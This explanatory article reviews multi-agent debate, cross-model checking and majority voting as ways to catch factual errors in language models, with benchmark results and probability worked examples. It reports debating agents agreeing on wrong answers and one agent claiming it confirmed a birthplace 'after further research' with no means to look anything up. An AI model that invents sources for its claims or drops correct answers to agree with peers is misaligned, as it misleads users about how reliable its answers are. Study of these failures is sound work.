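# Multi-agent debate and cross-model checking for factual accuracy

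## How several models can be used to catch factual errors

Multi-agent debate and cross-model checking use several language model runs to find false statements in answers. In a debate, copies of one model, or several different models, answer the same question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. In cross-model checking, one model questions the claims another has made, and the two need not end up agreeing. A much simpler alternative to both is to ask a model the question several times and keep the most common answer. Most experiments on these methods use exam questions and school mathematics, although the methods are appealing as a way to catch factual errors.

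### Hallucination and sampling

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It can write fluently about subjects it has no reliable information on, and a plausible falsehood produced this way is called a hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained invented cases.

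For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn.

Their explanation has two parts. The first is that a birthday is an arbitrary fact, which a model can't work out from patterns in the training text, so it has either learned the date or not. The paper compares writing a true statement with the easier task of labelling a given statement valid or invalid, and proves that the rate of false output is at least roughly twice the error rate on the labelling task. It follows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from its first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The second part is grading.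 Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score, and developers tune their models to do well on such tests.

The three different dates come from sampling. The software that runs a model draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls the draw. If the model gives token *i* a raw score $z_i$, its probability is proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. At $T=1$ the draw follows the model's probabilities; as $T$ falls towards zero, it approaches always picking the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. Repeated runs agree when the model has learned a fact firmly, because nearly all the probability is on one answer. Otherwise the probability is spread over many dates, and each run may produce a different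 one. In a calculation of several steps, one different draw near the start can change everything after it.

### Why agreement is a sign of truth, and no proof

Seeing three different birthdays for the same man reveals an error that any one of them alone would not. Comparing answers from different models can reveal errors in the same way. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of the man's dissertation, the models gave three different titles with three different years, none of them correct.

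Disagreement of this kind is informative because there are many ways to be wrong. An agent is one running instance of a language model that gives its own answer, and several agents may be copies of the same model. Two agents that guessed a birthday at random would agree about once in 365 tries, so a match suggests that something other than chance produced it. On a question with four options, two random guessers agree a quarter of the time, so a match is much weaker evidence. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the corresponding assumption for problems that take reasoning, which is that several lines of thought lead to the one correct answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers.

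There is decent evidence that the more often a model repeats an answer, the more likely that answer is to be right. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked OpenAI models each of their short factual questions 100 times at temperature 1 and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. For every model, accuracy rose with frequency. For o1-preview, the best calibrated, the two were roughly equal, so an answer that appeared in 60 of 100 runs was right about 60% of the time. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, found that on school mathematics the share of samples agreeing on an answer also closely tracked its accuracy.

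But errors are not always spread across many different answers. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten separate trials, it answered either 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1, so no vote among those ten answers could have produced it.

The training text can also lead many runs to the same mistake. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer an imitative falsehood when the model's training text makes it likely. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. People have written this often enough that a model that imitates human text well will repeat it. In the model families they tested, the largest versions were generally the least truthful. Later training has reduced such errors, so the 2021 scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the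 mechanism still matters for any group of agents that learned from overlapping text. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a related bias, reported in earlier research, in which a model may accept a conclusion because it appeared in the training text, regardless of the premise it is given.

### One question, three arrangements

Suppose someone asks three agents what year the Tarn Bridge, an imaginary bridge, opened to traffic. Construction began in 1927, and the bridge opened in 1931. The first agent answers 1931 and adds that construction began in 1927 and took four years. The second and third both answer 1927.

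The method that takes the least compute is to have the agents answer without seeing each other's answers, then choose the most common answer. In symbols, if agent *i* answers $a_i$, the majority vote selects the answer $a$ that maximises $\sum_i \mathbb{1}(a_i=a)$, where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. When all the answers come from one model sampled repeatedly, the method is called self-consistency. In this example, the vote returns 1927, which is wrong. The first agent's remark about the four years of work has no effect because a vote counts only final answers. If only one agent had mixed up the dates, the vote would have returned 1931 with three short calls. Voting also requires answers that can be matched and counted, so it can't choose between differently worded biographies of the same person.

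In a debate, the agents start from the same three answers. In each round, every agent receives the others' latest answers and reasons, then gives an updated answer. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes this procedure and reports higher scores than a single agent's on all six of its tasks. In the bridge case, the second and third agents might identify 1927 as the year building began and change their answers to 1931. But the first agent might instead switch from 1931 to the majority's answer, leaving the group unanimous and wrong. If the agents still differ after the last round, a vote over their final answers decides the result. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) therefore treats a plain vote as a debate with zero rounds, which makes it possible to test what the rounds add. On its seven benchmarks,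 the vote alone accounted for most of the gain.

In the third arrangement, a checking model tests another agent's claim, and the two don't have to reach a common answer. Given the third agent's claim that the bridge opened in 1927, the checker might generate two follow-up questions for that agent: when did building begin, and how long did it take? If the answers are 1927 and four years, they contradict the claim, and the checker can flag it even if it can't supply the correct date. The output may then be a warning without a date. This method fails when a false claim is consistent with the agent's other answers, or when the checker has learned the same wrong date and confirms it.

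Any of these methods can include a judge, which is a model or a person that reads the agents' answers or arguments and decides which to accept. Unlike the vote, a judge could choose 1931 against the majority if it found the first agent's account of the building work convincing.

### What the tests measure

The type of test determines whether a result is evidence about factual accuracy. Some tests require information that the question does not contain, so an agent must have learned it. Others provide all the necessary information and measure how well the agent reasons from it.

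SimpleQA, a question set built by Wei and colleagues, tests little besides stored knowledge. A typical item asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Two people had to reach the same answer independently before a question could enter the set. At least one of four answers from OpenAI models also had to be wrong, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a model errs on ordinary questions. Grading separates wrong answers from refusals to attempt a question. GPT-4o got 38.2% right and declined only 1%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and declined 35%, so Claude was more accurate on the questions it attempted. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned selection of 1,000 of these questions, for use without search or other tools.

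For longer answers, Du and colleagues had models write biographies of well-known computer scientists. ChatGPT then compared each biography with a list of facts from Wikipedia, one fact at a time. Du and colleagues acknowledge that this check misses an invented prize or post if no fact on the list bears on it. Hallucinations are additions of this kind, so the score only partly measures them.

TruthfulQA tests models with questions that some people answer wrongly because they hold false beliefs. The questions cover health, law, conspiracy theories and other subjects. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "no comment" passes. In the original tests, the best model was truthful on 58% of the questions and a human participant on 94%.

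MMLU is harder to classify as a test of facts or of reasoning. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected exam and practice questions in 57 subjects, from US history to college mathematics, and they say that the test requires both knowledge and problem solving. One question is which vessel a surgeon damaged in a thyroid operation, and another is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. But papers on debate tend to treat MMLU as a test of facts. Choi and colleagues list its formal logic questions as factual question answering, and Du and colleagues illustrate a debate on "factual tasks" with a puzzle about integers on the faces of a cube, which requires algebra but no factual knowledge. A gain on MMLU as a whole could therefore come entirely from better reasoning.

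*CommonsenseQA* tests common knowledge that people rarely look up. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) paid online workers to write the questions, such as where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day (at a waterfall). People answer 89% of them correctly. The questions require everyday knowledge and usually a small inference, but no dates, names or citations.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a benchmark that mainly tests reasoning. It has 1,319 test problems, according to *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (2024). In one problem that Du and colleagues use as an illustration, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, so the total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. Because all the information is in the question, an agent can check each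 step of another agent's solution, which it cannot do with a bare claim about who won an award.

| Test | Source | Size | Form of answer | Mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Wei and colleagues | 4,326 questions | A name, date or number | Stored knowledge |
| Biographies | Du and colleagues | 524 people | A list of facts | Stored knowledge |
| TruthfulQA | Lin and colleagues | 817 questions | A sentence or a choice | Knowledge against misconceptions |
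| MMLU | Hendrycks and colleagues | 15,908 questions | One of four options | Both, depending on subject |
| CommonsenseQA | Talmor and colleagues | 12,247 questions | One of five options | Everyday knowledge, some inference |
| GSM8K | Cobbe and colleagues | About 8,500 problems | A number | Reasoning |

### Origins before 2023

Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, from the 1980s, explores the idea that a mind might consist of many simple parts, none of them intelligent alone. Du and colleagues name the book as an inspiration for their debates, though it gave them a general idea more than a method.

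In self-consistency, Wang and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning before each answer, sampled 40 such solutions per question and took the majority answer. With Google's PaLM-540B, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%, while on CommonsenseQA it rose only from 79.0% to 80.7%. The larger gain on GSM8K fits the view that voting helps most when many lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, though GSM8K also left more room for improvement. Factual recall also improved on HotpotQA, whose questions each require combining several facts. The share of exact answers rose from 28.9% to 33.8% without any documents to consult.

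The word "debate" also has an older, different use. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for them to judge directly. In this zero-sum game, two agents each state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. In the paper's example, the agents are asked where to go on holiday, and one proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to consider only the line of argument the agents chose to pursue, not every argument about where to go.

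Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". "AI safety via debate" treats this as an empirical question, but shows why it could hold. Suppose one agent miscounts the primes below a million. Its opponent asks for the count in each half of the range, picks a half where the count is wrong, and repeats the process on that half. After about 20 halvings, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which a judge can check even if they could never have done the whole count.

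An agent loses this game if it switches its answer, whereas in multi-agent debate the agents reach agreement by switching. Results also depend on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested the supervised version with people and weaker language models as judges. Combining several human judges by a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No way of combining several model judges improved accuracy significantly, and in some settings debate made the models' judgements worse.

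## The debate procedure and the gains first reported for it

In a preprint released in May 2023 and published in revised form in 2024, Du and colleagues reported the gains that later studies set out to test. Their procedure has no judge and uses only ordinary prompts, so it works with any model that takes and returns text, including commercial models whose internals are secret.

### From separate answers to a common one

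Each agent starts in its own conversation, with the same model and the same question. Once all the agents have answered, a short program copies the others' full answers, including their reasoning, into each agent's conversation and prompts that agent for an updated answer. The agent can compare the others' answers with its own earlier one. The experimenter can have the program repeat this step any number of times.

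In symbols, let $M$ be the model, $h_i$ everything in agent *i*'s conversation so far, and $x_i^{(t)}$ the agent's full response after $t$ rounds. Then

$$x_i^{(t+1)} \sim M\left(h_i,\ \{x_j^{(t)} : j \neq i\}\right),$$

where $\sim$ means that the response is sampled. Apart from the question and the instructions, everything in the brackets is text that copies of $M$ wrote. The agents can find slips in one another's work, and one copy may recall something another missed, but no new information comes in from outside. That is a bigger limitation for a date of birth than for a sum.

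The treasure chest problem, whose answer is 595, shows how an agent can correct its answer in stages. One agent solves it correctly. The other gets the algebra wrong, tries a few values and settles on 225. After reading the correct solution, the second agent accepts that there are 140 rubies but keeps its mistaken rule for the emeralds, so it computes 2 × 140 − 35 = 245 emeralds and a total of 560. It reaches 595 only after another exchange.

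Du and colleagues count the agents' first, independent answers as round one. Their standard design of "three agents and two rounds" therefore has only one exchange, and the agents write six answers in total.

The wording of the request affects how readily the agents change their answers. A "short" prompt asks for an updated answer "based off the opinion of other agents", while a "long" prompt offers those opinions "as additional advice". The prompts are named for the length of the debate they tend to produce. On GSM8K, after two exchanges, GPT-3.5 agents agreed 96.1% of the time with the short prompt and 92.3% with the long one. Agents given the long prompt agreed more slowly, but their final answers were more accurate.

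The reasoning that agents share also seems to matter. When Du and colleagues let agents see only one another's final answers, debate's score fell from 85.0% to 81.6% on GSM8K and from 71.1% to 63.0% on MMLU, where it did no better than a single agent.

### The reported gains

The main experiments used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a March 2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT. Du and colleagues compared debate with a single answer, with self-reflection (one agent checks its own answer once) and with a majority vote. The arithmetic problems were expressions such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27. In the chess task, the model had to name a legal destination square for a given piece. All figures are percentages.

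| Task | One agent | Self-reflection | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 72.1 ± 4.5 | 69.0 (2023), 75.0 (2024) | 81.8 ± 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 ± 4.2 | 75.0 ± 4.3 | 81.0 ± 3.9 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |
| MMLU | 63.9 ± 4.8 | 57.7 ± 5.0 | None (2023), 67.0 (2024) | 71.1 ± 4.6 |
| Biographies | 66.0 ± 2.2 | 68.3 ± 2.9 | None | 73.8 ± 2.3 |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3 ± 2.6 | 38.8 ± 2.9 | None (2023), 36.0 (2024) | 45.2 ± 2.9 |

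Debate comes first in every row, but some of these leads are weak evidence. The MMLU and GSM8K scores rest on 100 questions each. If a method gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which for 63.9% of 100 questions is 4.8 points, as in the table. The standard error of the gap between two such scores is larger, about $\sqrt{4.8^2+4.6^2}\approx 6.6$ points for MMLU. The gain there was 7.2 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide more than a quarter of the time. This calculation treats the two scores as independent, but every method answered the same questions, so the true uncertainty may be smaller. Calculating it would require the number of questions that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and the table has only totals.

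The arithmetic gain of 14.8 points and the biography gain of 7.8 are both more than twice their estimated errors. The GSM8K result also looks stronger with more data, because Du and colleagues ran two further sets of 100 problems. Averaged over the three sets, one agent scored 73.7%, the vote 77.7% and debate 83.3%. I doubt luck explains the ten-point gap between debate and a single agent. Debate's lead over the vote is 5.7 points with an error of about 3, which is suggestive at best.

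The vote is the more important comparison, since it also uses several answers but needs no exchange. Du and colleagues' 2023 preprint had no vote for the factual tasks, so it was unclear how much of the MMLU gain came from debate and how much from asking more than once. They added one in the 2024 version and reported that the vote used six answers, to match the six that three debating agents write. In the 2024 results, debate leads the vote by 4.1 points on MMLU and by 6.8 points on arithmetic, down from 12.8 on arithmetic in the preprint.

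Adding agents helped only on some tasks. On arithmetic, ten agents with one exchange scored 96%, compared with 81.8% for three. On MMLU, ten agents scored 71.0%, the same as three, and a vote of fifty answers scored 67.0%, the same as a vote of six. A plausible explanation is that calculation errors differ between runs, so more runs help to cancel them, whereas a fact the model never learned is missing from every copy. Both graphs that show accuracy rising steadily with the number of agents and rounds come from the arithmetic task.

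Du and colleagues also tested debate with GPT-4, where it raised MMLU from 82% to 88% (the vote scored 84%) and MATH, a set of competition problems, from 47% to 56% (the vote scored 45%). With a much weaker model, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, debate raised MMLU from 41.0% to 47.7% (the vote scored 43.3%). Several of these leads are within the error, but debate scored highest in every comparison.

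### What the biography score counts

Of these tasks, the biographies come closest to measuring hallucination, so their grading deserves a closer look. For each fact on the Wikipedia list, ChatGPT answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain", depending on whether the biography was consistent with it. The uncertain ones dropped out, which makes the score

$$\frac{\text{yes}}{\text{yes}+\text{no}}.$$

Leaving statements out of a biography can therefore raise its score. Suppose the list has ten facts and ChatGPT answers yes to six, no to three and uncertain to one, for a score of 67%. If the agents then delete one false statement without replacing it, one "no" may become "uncertain", which would raise the score to 75%. Du and colleagues report that agents do tend to disagree about facts the model is unsure of and leave them out of the revised text. This is an improvement for a reader who wants fewer falsehoods,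 but the higher score doesn't mean that the agents get more facts right.

Invented prizes, which can't be detected by checking against the list, are a larger problem. In one debate about the computer scientist David S. Johnson, an agent credits him with the 2013 Turing Award, which went to Leslie Lamport. After the exchange, the biography still includes the false award and also mentions the Knuth Prize, which came from the other agent's draft. The error probably wouldn't lower the biography's score.

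ChatGPT applied the grading rule it was given reasonably well. Du and colleagues checked 100 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 93. In six of the other seven, ChatGPT had called a fact inconsistent with the biography when the biography only left part of it out. In the seventh, it accepted the fact that a person had died as consistent with a biography describing their current job.

There is no vote to compare debate with, so the nearest substitute is self-reflection, which scored 68.3% to debate's 73.8%. However, debate used three agents with two attempts each, compared with one agent with two attempts for self-reflection.

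### Recovering from wrong answers, and agreeing on them

A vote can only return an answer that some agent gave. Du and colleagues claim that debate can do better, and give examples in which every agent starts out wrong but the group ends up right. In one, two agents asked for 10 + 20 × 23 + 3 − 11 × 18 first answer 269 and 369. After one exchange, both give the correct answer, 275.

This claim is important because it describes something voting can't do even in principle. But the examples don't establish how often it happens or whether the other agent's message helped. An agent may get a sum right on a second attempt without any help. Self-reflection also gives a second attempt, and it improved arithmetic by about 5 points but slightly lowered the GSM8K score, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain all of debate's gain. It could still explain some of the individual recoveries.

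During a debate, an agent may change a wrong answer to a right one, which is a correction, or a right answer to a wrong one, which is a corruption. Du and colleagues include a debate that contains both. The agents must find how many toys an hour a factory's fifth worker makes. The factory has an order for 400 toys. Two workers make 6 toys an hour each, two others make 4 each, and after ten hours the five workers together are 20 toys short, so the fifth makes (380 − 200) / 10 = 18 an hour. The two agents first answer 22 and 2. After the first exchange, one of them reaches 18. In the second exchange, both divide 18 by five for no good reason and give 3.6 as their final answer.

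In the preprint, Du and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes converge on a wrong answer and then confidently affirm it. The agents reached consensus on roughly 89% of arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU questions. With the chat version of Llama 2, the agents agreed on every MMLU question by the end of the debate, and 47.7% of their answers were correct. If both figures come from the same runs, more than half of those unanimous answers were wrong.

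Du and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models agreeable. They compared the chat model with a Llama model that had not had this training, and the Llama agents agreed on only 74.3% of MMLU questions.

Agreeable agents are a particular problem on factual questions. In another example, two agents disagree about whether the computer scientist Tomás Lozano-Pérez was born in Spain or Cuba. The agent that answered Spain switches to Cuba and states that it has confirmed this "after further research", although it had no way to look anything up. Cuba is correct, but the other agent had only asserted it without giving an argument to check, so the two could also have agreed on Spain.

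However, Du and colleagues found it very hard to talk an agent out of an answer that many copies of the model had given from the start. They suggest using this resistance to persuasion to measure how firmly a model holds a fact. The resistance protects firmly learned misconceptions as well as truths. *Observations for doing debate with models behind APIs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a similar biography debate between two agents that did not work well because the models switched sides too readily.

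### Two opponents and a judge

One remedy for easy agreement is to assign an agent to object. Liang, He and colleagues (2023) built their version of debate around this idea in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. They were worried about what they call degeneration of thought, in which a model that has confidently settled on an answer produces no new ideas when asked to reflect, even if the answer is wrong.

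Their "affirmative" debater answers first. The prompt for the "negative" debater states that it disagrees and asks for its reasons and its own answer. They take turns, and each reads the whole debate so far before speaking. After each exchange, another language model acts as judge and ends the debate if it decides that the debaters have found the correct solution. If they haven't after three exchanges, the judge extracts an answer from the transcript. These experiments used a temperature of zero, so two copies with the same prompt would have given nearly the same answer. The roles create the disagreement that random sampling creates in the other procedure.

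One of their puzzles is to find how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius. The model alone answered 3, the ratio of the circumferences, and kept that answer after reflection. In the debate, the negative debater objected that the trip around the large circle adds one more turn, and the judge accepted the correct answer, 4.

On 200 arithmetic puzzles of this kind, GPT-3.5-Turbo got 26.0% right alone, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37.0% with debate, while GPT-4 alone got 51.0%. The other test was translating Chinese sentences whose literal reading is wrong. One means "destroy a division of the enemy", but GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 both translated it as "eat up an enemy division". For sentences with an ambiguous word, professional translators rated GPT-3.5-Turbo at 3.14 out of 5 alone and 3.78 with debate, higher than GPT-4's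 3.41.

Neither test measures the recall of facts, and both consist of items on which the obvious answer is wrong, which strongly favors an agent whose job is to disagree with the first answer. On ordinary questions, the first answer is often right, so the objection is often wrong. Du and colleagues ran this method on their own tasks, and it scored 51.5% on arithmetic, 61.0% on GSM8K and 46.0% on MMLU, about 15 to 18 points below a single agent on each. They were testing a rival method, so their results call for some caution, but the gaps are far too large to be noise.

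Liang and colleagues found that translations were worse when the prompt told debaters to disagree on every point than when it allowed some agreement. Forcing debates to continue after the judge would have stopped them also lowered quality. Du and colleagues tried a milder use of roles on MMLU, having the agents answer as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, and accuracy with debate rose from 71.1% to 74.2%.

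The judge may also introduce bias. With GPT-4 as judge, a GPT-4 debater beat a GPT-3.5-Turbo debater 136 to 52 when GPT-4 spoke second and 120 to 77 when it spoke first. Liang and colleagues interpret this as the judge preferring its own model. That may be right, but GPT-4 was also the better translator, so a fair judge would have favoured it too. Having GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same pairs would have helped to separate the two explanations.

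### Who reads whose answers

The two procedures also differ in speaking order. In the first, all the agents revise at the same time, using the answers from the previous round. In the second, they take turns. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CortexDebate*, sort debate methods into parallel and sequential ones on this basis, and note that sequential debates get slower with every agent added because each has to wait for the ones before it. Parallel debates avoid the wait, but two agents can each adopt the other's answer and still disagree.

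If every agent receives every other agent's answer, a round with $n$ agents requires them to read $n(n-1)$ answers in total, which is 6 for three agents and 90 for ten. The text soon becomes too long for the models to handle well. In the translation debates, going from two debaters to four lowered the human rating from 3.69 to 3.49. In a sample of the transcripts, Liang and colleagues found debaters forgetting what others had argued. Du and colleagues report a similar problem in long debates.

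Centralised communication deals with this by passing the answers through a single point. Du and colleagues tried a simple form of it, in which each agent reads one summary of the others' answers instead of the full answers. Accuracy rose from 85.0% to 87.0% on GSM8K and from 71.1% to 73.0% on MMLU. Each gain is about two more correct answers on 100 questions, so it is safest to conclude only that summaries did no harm. A summary could do harm if it left out an important detail. In the Tarn Bridge example, a summary reporting two votes for 1927 and one for 1931 would omit the remark about four years of construction, which was the only clue that the majority had mixed up the dates.

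With sparse communication, each agent reads the answers of only some of the others. If ten agents form a ring and each reads its two neighbours' answers, the agents read 20 answers per round in total instead of 90. Both wrong and right answers should then take longer to reach the whole group.

Sun and colleagues choose the connections afresh in every round. For each pair of agents, they estimate how much agent *j* would gain from reading agent *i*:

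$$W_{i\to j}=\frac{C\times R\times I}{S}.$$

Here $C$ measures how capable agent *i*'s model is, based on its size and the amount of text it trained on. $R$ is the average confidence agent *i* has stated in its own answers, $I$ is how much its answers have differed from agent *j*'s, and $S$ is higher the less agent *i* has taken part so far. Agent *j* then reads text only from agents whose weight is at least the average for *j*. In teams of five different models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this cut the text an agent read by up to 71%, and Sun and colleagues report accuracy up to 10 points above competing methods on MATH.

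Those main results come from 100 questions per benchmark. Each experiment ran three times on the same questions, so repeating them doesn't show whether the sample happened to suit the method. Sun and colleagues report similar results from larger samples on four of the eight benchmarks, which makes a lucky sample less likely. In the formula, $C$ is the same for every question, whether or not the model learned the fact at issue, and $R$ depends on what the agent reports about itself. A large model would therefore get a high weight if it were confidently wrong and the only one to make that error.

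## How much of the gain comes from voting

Agents can take a majority vote on their first answers without reading one another's, so the difference between the debate score and the vote score shows how much that reading adds. The vote's own contribution depends on how often the model gets each question wrong and whether its wrong answers are the same.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a question has a right answer and a single plausible wrong one, and each of $n$ agents independently picks the right one with probability $p$. If $n$ is odd, the vote succeeds when more than half the agents are right, which has probability

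$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If three agents are each independently right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability $p^3+3p^2(1-p)$, which covers three right answers or exactly two. At $p=0.7$, this is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, and five agents reach 0.837. At $p=0.4$, three agents fall to 0.352 and five to 0.317. Voting amplifies whichever answer is more likely, so it lowers accuracy when agents are more likely to be wrong than right.

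For copies of one model, independence is a reasonable assumption on any single question, because every run draws from the same probabilities without seeing the others. But $p$ varies from question to question, and a benchmark score averages over that variation. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of being right on each of 60% of the questions and a 0.3 chance on each of the other 40%. One agent scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. A vote of five gets 99.1% of the easier questions right and 16.3% of the harder ones, which also averages 0.66 because the gain on the easier questions and the loss on the harder ones cancel out.

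| Chance that one agent is right | One agent | Three | Five | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on every question | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.901 |
| 0.4 on every question | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.267 |
| 0.66 on every question | 0.660 | 0.732 | 0.780 | 0.845 |
| 0.9 on 60% of questions, 0.3 on 40% | 0.660 | 0.670 | 0.660 | 0.639 |

A single agent is equally accurate in the last two rows, but a vote among nine agents raises accuracy to 0.845 in the first and lowers it to 0.639 in the second. With more agents, accuracy in the bottom row would approach 0.60, the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most likely answer. So you can't predict from a model's average score whether voting will help it.

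Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.4 and three wrong answers have 0.2 each. A vote of five that breaks ties at random is right 51% of the time, because the wrong votes split. With only one possible wrong answer, it was right 31.7% of the time. Calculation slips tend to produce many different numbers, so voting works well against them. In the Tarn Bridge example, however, the error leads to a single year, 1927. If a model confuses the two dates six times out of ten, adding agents only makes the group more likely to return 1927.

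So the right answer doesn't need a majority, but it does need to be the most likely one. Choi and colleagues prove a version of this for large groups. Let $K$ be the number of possible answers, $N$ the number of agents, and $\Delta$ the gap in probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. If $\Delta$ is positive and $N>K/\Delta^2$, the vote is right with probability at least

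$$1-e^{-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}\,-\,1\right)^2}.$$

In the example with four answers, $\Delta=0.2$, so the bound applies only above 100 agents, and it guarantees 99% accuracy at 1,000. Real votes in small groups are much more accurate than the bound guarantees, and Choi and colleagues prove a separate result for such groups. The theorem shows that with enough agents, the right answer wins even if its lead is slight, and the same reasoning applies to a wrong answer that has the lead.

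### Seven benchmarks with and without the exchange

Choi and colleagues measured voting and debate separately, using five agents and two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. They tested three communication patterns (every agent reading all the others, sparse, and centralised) for two, three and five rounds each, giving nine debate settings per model. The single-agent scores are averages of five runs.

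The table gives accuracy in percent and includes the debate setting with the highest average for each model. Both settings used two rounds, with every agent reading all the others' responses for Qwen and sparse communication for Llama. HellaSwag tests whether the model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, and HH-RLHF tests whether its preferences between chatbot replies match people's.

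| Benchmark | Qwen alone | Qwen vote | Qwen debate | Llama alone | Llama vote | Llama debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 73.2 | 89.0 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 73.9 | 87.3 | 81.3 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 | 80.1 |
| MMLU, formal logic | 49.0 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 37.9 | 51.6 | 46.8 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
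| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 67.7 | 78.0 | 75.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 44.4 | 49.7 | 52.7 |
| Average | 72.0 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.9 |

On average, voting added 4.9 points for Qwen and 10.4 for Llama, while the best debate setting added 1.7 and 7.9. Voting also used only five answers per question, whereas five agents that answer once and then revise twice write fifteen.

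Qwen's average depends heavily on arithmetic, however, where voting reached 99% and debate scored below a single agent. On the other six benchmarks, voting averages 73.2% and the same debate setting 73.4%, so the two are about level. With Llama, voting still leads by 2.3 points when arithmetic is excluded. The safest conclusion is that the exchange between agents added nothing on average for Qwen outside arithmetic and did some harm for Llama.

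The choice of debate setting also matters. Six of Qwen's nine debate settings averaged below the single agent's 72.0%, although Choi and colleagues write that debate consistently outperforms the single agent. The three centralised settings did worst, at 65.5% to 66.7%. Someone who picked a debate design without testing it could easily have done worse than with a single agent.

The clearest exceptions, where debate beat the vote, were professional medicine and CommonsenseQA with Qwen. All nine debate settings beat the vote on both, so the result doesn't depend on picking a lucky setting. But the leads are small. The scores are consistent with test sets of 272 and 300 questions, so the best debate setting was probably six questions ahead on medicine and eight on CommonsenseQA. The nine settings also aren't independent confirmations, because they all started from similar answers by the same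 model to the same questions. With Llama, the vote won on both benchmarks.

In these results, a single agent's score is also a poor predictor of the gain from voting. Qwen alone scored about 80% on both arithmetic and professional medicine. If it had the same chance of being right on every question, and each question had only one possible wrong answer, a vote of five would score about 95% on arithmetic and 93% on medicine. The actual scores were 99% and 79%. On arithmetic, the wrong answers must have been scattered enough for the right one to win even with fewer than three votes. On medicine, voting gained less than a point, probably because Qwen repeated the same answer on most questions, right or wrong. The subject alone doesn't determine the gain, since Llama's vote gained 7.6 points on the same medicine questions.

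A larger model gave similar results. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate setting 94.0%, and on HellaSwag they tied at 86.7%. On its own, the larger model scored only 75.7% on GSM8K, lower than the 7-billion-parameter version. Something other than mathematical ability, such as answers the grading program couldn't read, may have lowered that score and inflated the gain from both methods.

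Choi and colleagues then gave the agents different roles, such as doctor, psychologist and programmer. On GSM8K, the vote scored 93.7% and the best debate 89.0%. On professional medicine, debate again scored slightly higher, at 84.2% to 82.4%. They also tried debate on summaries of news articles, where there is no common answer to count. The best agent's score for word overlap with a reference summary hardly changed, from 0.276 alone to 0.283 after three rounds. This is some evidence about longer text, but word overlap is a poor measure of whether a summary is true.

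### Comparisons with the same number of answers
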